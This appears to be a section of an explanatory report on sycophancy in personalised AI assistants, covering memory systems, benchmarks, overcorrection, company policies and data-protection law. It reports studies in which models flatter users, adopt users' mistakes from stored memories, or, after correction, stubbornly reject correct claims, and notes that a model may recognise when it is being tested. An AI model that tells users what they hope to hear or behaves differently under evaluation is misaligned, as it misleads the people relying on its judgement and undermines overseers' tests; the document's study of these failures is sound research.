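An assistant can adapt its manner to each user while giving everyone in the same circumstances the same assessment of the facts and risks. Kelley and Riedl argue that personalisation would ideally affect only tone, empathy and rapport, which they call "affective alignment", and not the beliefs a model adopts or how firmly it holds them, which they call "epistemic alignment". Several remedies bring models closer to this ideal, but some discard useful information about the user, and others make the model reject correct claims.

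### Keeping manner and judgement apart

A developer can separate style from content in the model's instructions. The prompt in *PersonaFactory* (2026), a system that gives AI models synthetic personas and response styles, sets eight features of an answer's style, including warmth, jargon and emoji. Separate content rules apply whatever the style. The model must keep every fact, step and number the answer needs, must not invent facts to fit the style, and must put correctness before style if they conflict.

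Certainty, one of the eight features, affects what a response claims as well as how it sounds. Adding "probably" to "You'll recover your moving costs in a year" weakens the claim. A user who likes confident answers should get the version without "probably" only if the evidence supports it.

*Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) applies a stricter separation to fact-checking. One model explains the same verdict in four styles and is instructed to preserve its meaning, scope, uncertainty and qualifications, and another model audits the explanations. But each style may use different evidence, so two readers can get the same verdict and learn different facts. This matters more for advice, because in the stock-ranking experiment the choice of arguments changed people's decisions even though the recommendation stayed the same.

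### Hard cases

Some advice properly depends on the person's values. Suppose the assistant scores both cities out of ten for the man with the job offer:

| | Bristol | Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 7 | 5 |
| Closeness to family | 3 | 8 |
| Total if money counts for 80% | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Total if money counts for 40% | 4.6 | 6.8 |

He decides how much money and family matter, and the advice should follow his weights, but his hopes should not affect the scores. If the assistant raised Bristol's family score from 3 to 7 because he sounded keen to go, Bristol would win even with money at 40 per cent (7.0 against 6.8). The advice would seem to reflect his values but would mislead him about the choice.

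Risks can also depend on the person. Advice to skip meals may be safe for one user but dangerous for another who has diabetes. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) therefore tests models with background facts about the user. It also rewrites the same five facts in several styles, which helps separate the effect of a user's circumstances from the effect of how they write.

A novice may need a simpler answer. The assistant can leave out technical terms and minor exceptions, but not a risk that might change what the person does. It could skip the tax rules on pensions and still tell the man that he would lose his current employer's contributions.

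If a user asks for agreement, the assistant has to work out what they want it to agree with. Suppose a man asks about moving to Bristol. If he has already signed the contract and wants encouragement, the assistant can tell him what is good about the city. If he wants the best case for moving, it can write one and label it as one-sided. But if he wants to hear that he will recover his costs in four and a half months, it should tell him that it will take twelve months.

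Models often bend their judgement when adapting to a user. In the Meta experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models given no personal information agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of messages that showed little openness to disagreement, compared with 14.0 per cent of messages that showed a lot.

Another user might ask for constant criticism. The assistant can drop the politeness and search hard for objections, but it should still say how serious each one is. If the only flaw in the man's budget is a forgotten parking permit, a long list of faults would mislead him.

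### Withholding the profile

Profiles make models more agreeable, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a question calls for correction. The system would first have to recognise such questions. Bensal and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict when stored memories would make a model abandon a correct answer, but most scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

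Withholding everything can also remove facts needed for a good answer. If the man's profile mentions that his father is ill, advice written without that fact might be impartial but useless. A better rule might be to keep his circumstances and withhold his opinions, tastes and inferred personality. Some notes would be hard to sort, such as "finds caring for his father exhausting".

Hu and colleagues found that filtering and compressing memories before the model used them only partly reduced the misuse of personal information, and often made the assistant worse at using memories it needed. They found a similar trade-off between memory systems. With GPT-4o-mini, a sophisticated system called MemOS scored 78 out of 100 for answering questions about past conversations, while a simple search of old chats scored 49. But the simple search scored higher for avoiding misuse, at 56 against 42.

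A fair test therefore has to check that an assistant still uses memories when it should. *PersistBench* has 200 cases in which stored beliefs might cause sycophancy, 200 in which irrelevant memories might affect the answer, and 100 in which the answer needs a memory. Of the 18 models tested, GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding sycophancy and ignoring irrelevant memories, but Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using helpful ones. The median failure rate on sycophancy was 97 per cent, but this does not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for cases likely to make them fail.

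### Storing better notes

Bensal and colleagues tested three changes to Mem0, the memory system that often kept a user's mistake and lost the assistant's correction. They also checked whether each change made the system worse at remembering past conversations.

| Change to the memory system | Adopted the user's mistake, moral questions | Adopted the user's mistake, science and medicine | Correct answers about past conversations |
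|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| A warning that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Notes that also draw on the assistant's replies | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Summaries of both sides of the conversation | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

Preserving the assistant's side of the conversation worked better than the warning and did not harm recall. But neither method is ready for a product. To get Mem0 to store the assistant's replies, the researchers labelled them as the user's, so the notes often recorded a mistake and its correction as one person's conflicting views. The summaries could not take in new information, so contradictions would build up.

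### Answering first and adapting afterwards

A system could also form its judgement before the model learns what the user hopes to hear:

1. The system removes the user's opinions, tastes and hopes from the request but keeps the relevant circumstances.
2. The model answers this neutral version.
3. A second step rewrites the answer to suit the user.
4. A checker compares the two versions and rejects the rewrite if it has changed the verdict, the figures, the risks or the degree of certainty.

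The fact-checking system in *Same Verdict, Different Readers* works in a similar way, but it starts with an existing verdict, whereas an assistant has to produce its own. Any mistake in the neutral answer would remain after the rewriting. Some questions are also hard to make neutral. For example, "Why is moving the right choice?" becomes a different question without the man's opinion.

Another method corrects the model while it is writing. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes a system that detects when a user's history is distorting a factual answer and adjusts the model's internal activity. The researchers tested it on factual and personal questions, so the system could not succeed just by ignoring the user. It improved factual accuracy without making the personal answers worse.

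### Comparing answers with and without the profile

Developers can check whether a user's profile helps by comparing answers generated with and without it. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator that could not see the profile preferred the answer written without it in 62.5 per cent of comparisons. When the evaluator could see the profile, it still preferred the unpersonalised answer in 54.8 per cent. Profiles were most useful when the answer depended on the user and the conversation had not yet revealed enough about them.

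*Less Is Personal* (2026) gives a profile credit only if the model does better with it than with no profile, which is a sensible minimum standard. It also swaps in similar records from other people, because a record may help just by giving the model a good example. But the method measures how well the model predicts a reference answer. If that answer came from a user who was wrong, a profile could score well by helping the model repeat the mistake.

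Comparing a personalised answer with an unpersonalised one can also reveal omissions that a user who saw only the personalised answer would be unlikely to notice. Wang and colleagues found that both profiles and retrieved memories made models omit useful options, and that these omissions reinforced social stereotypes.

The man can try a rough version himself by asking his question again with memory switched off. If the assistant recommends Bristol with his profile and Leeds without it, some relevant fact should explain the difference, such as his partner's job. He should repeat the test a few times, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

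### Prompts and training

Telling a model not to be sycophantic is easy but unreliable. *SWAY* (2026) tested an instruction not to be sycophantic or let the user's premise influence the answer. The instruction made some models less sycophantic and others more so. It worked best on Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, but even they remained partly sycophantic.

Training could change the behaviour more deeply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest collecting ratings from more representative groups and balancing the data so that it does not favour agreement too often when the user is wrong. Li and colleagues, who proposed the three-part test for sycophancy, would give user satisfaction less weight when it conflicts with a necessary correction. They would also have the assistant intervene when someone keeps asking for validation of a weak premise. Neither paper tested these proposals.

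### Overcorrection

A remedy for sycophancy can make a model stubborn. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that deferring to a user's false claim is partly a side effect of the useful ability to revise an answer in light of new information. They added claims to multiple-choice questions and varied who made them. Models followed apparently credible sources far more often than they followed users. Models also deferred to the user about as often when told that the user would never see the answer as when they weren't told this. Pleasing the user therefore doesn't fully explain the deference, at least on factual questions.

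The researchers then compared how often models accepted claims from users and from sources described as reliable. Half of the claims were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, and half were wrong answers to questions it had got right.

| | Accepted the user's claim | Accepted the reliable source's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

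Opus 5 looks much better when tested only for sycophancy, but it also ignored most of the information from the reliable sources. Sonnet 5 accepted almost everything from those sources, including the false claims. Shapira and colleagues consider this reasonable, because a model can judge a claim only by the evidence it has. Prompts against sycophancy made models less likely to accept claims from either users or reliable sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the four frontier models).

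Adjusting a model's internal activity can have the same drawback. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested both sides of each topic on Llama 3 8B, a small model. Before any adjustment, the model agreed both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. An adjustment meant to reduce sycophancy cut agreement on topics like this by 89 per cent. But it also cut agreement with well-established facts, such as the Earth being round, by 14 to 20 per cent, depending on how Buchan grouped the statements.

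A test can detect both errors by including users who are right as well as users who are wrong. Suppose three models each respond to 100 correct claims and 100 incorrect ones:

| | Agrees with correct claims | Agrees with incorrect claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 60 | 35 |
| Model B | 45 | 10 | 35 |
| Model C | 90 | 20 | 70 |

Model B is far less sycophantic than Model A but no better at telling valid claims from invalid ones. If 800 of 1,000 users were right, Model A would respond wrongly to 160 of them, Model B to 460 and Model C to 120. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use the rate of inappropriate agreement, which does not count challenges to valid claims, so developers should report those as well.

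*Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts how often models abandon right answers and how often they correct wrong ones when a user challenges them. The balance depends on how much the model can write before it answers. When it has room to reason, even a challenge that contains no new information can help it correct itself.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all say they want less sycophancy. The Decoder reported in February 2025 that OpenAI's expanded Model Spec instructed models not to be "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI also described a warm, empathetic default style in that version and explained how it could be adapted. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI said it wanted AI that more people could understand and help shape. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, opposes sycophancy and lets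 users ask for blunt or harsh feedback. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said the model was less sycophantic than its predecessors.

The companies also let users change the assistant's manner and control its memory. The dates below are release dates, and the features may have changed since.

| | Manner | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Preset personalities, including Friendly, Candid and Cynical (November 2025) | An option to stop it using past chats (April 2025) |
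| Claude | Preset and custom writing styles (November 2024) | A summary that users can read and edit, and incognito chats (September 2025) |
| Gemini | Saved preferences (November 2024) | An option to stop it using past chats, and temporary chats (August 2025) |

These controls are useful, but ChatGPT shows only part of what it remembers, so a user who deletes a note may not know what else affected an answer. Rahman and colleagues note that ChatGPT also asks people whether they like its personality and uses their replies to adapt. That is a reasonable way to choose a tone, but a user could answer "yes" because the assistant keeps agreeing with them.

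In a 2026 study, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of all the conversations, 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Relationships made up 12 per cent of the conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 0.25 / 0.09). Anthropic used the findings to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

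In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. It qualified this by mentioning "wet blanket" responses, which suggests that it also looks for overcorrection. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the safety instructions used on claude.ai improved some of the model's responses, so testing the model alone may not show how the product behaves.

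In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI says the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. It also found that the model was less likely than earlier ones to add excessive or judgemental caveats. Neither the guideline nor the finding shows how often the model agrees with false claims. OpenAI warns that its alignment tests do not establish that the model is reliable in every setting, partly because the model may recognise when it is being tested.

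### Who should decide?

Some people argue that users should be free to choose an agreeable or combative assistant, since tastes differ and adults already choose friends, newspapers and therapists in a similar way. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), people compared workplace messages written in their own style with generic ones. Some thought the personalised messages sounded like them, while others found the tone too excited or emotional. The researchers concluded that people should choose how much a system adapts to their style.

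But if the man picks a "supportive" tone in January, he has not agreed to be misled about a sum in June. His choice may also affect other people, such as a partner who has to move with him or a sister to whom he owes an apology.

Others object mainly to hidden steering, even when it is meant to help. If an assistant secretly decides that a man is too analytical and starts asking about his feelings, his decision may improve. But he doesn't know why it is asking, so he can't tell it that he has already discussed those feelings with his partner. He may also disagree with the developer about what a good decision looks like. Cai and colleagues would require informed consent for antagonistic AI, and the same argument applies to gentler attempts to change how someone thinks.

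Disclosure may not be enough, because in the stock-ranking experiment tailored arguments changed people's rankings even though they noticed the personalisation and felt influenced by it. Rahman and colleagues therefore want assistants to show users their goals and how they use personal information, and to let users control the personalisation. For example, an assistant could tell the man, "You haven't mentioned your partner, so I'm asking about her job", and offer to stop asking such questions. He could then correct the assumption, refuse the question or ask for an answer that doesn't use his profile.

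Companies have commercial reasons to do less than this, because people tend to prefer agreeable assistants. Ratings alone can therefore reward the wrong behaviour. Rahman and colleagues recommend also measuring changes in people's decisions. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) takes a similar approach, comparing an objective assistant, an ordinary one and two sycophantic ones on users' approval, changes of opinion and writing quality.

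Getting this right matters more as assistants learn more about people's lives. In June 2026 ChatGPT began letting users connect financial accounts and save "financial memories". Rahman and colleagues cite a survey in which one in five Americans who had followed AI financial advice acted on it immediately, and nearly a third said it had hurt their finances.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that quietly encouraged the man to think about his feelings, or most flattery.

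Data protection law is more useful for challenging a profile. In the EU and the UK, personal data can include a company's guesses about how someone thinks. People have a right to request a copy of their data and have mistakes corrected, and they can often object to profiling. Companies need a legal basis for using the data, but not necessarily consent. Stricter rules apply to data about some subjects, including health and political opinions. The man could ask what his assistant has recorded about him and dispute the label "analytical", but these rights would not guarantee him an honest answer about Bristol.
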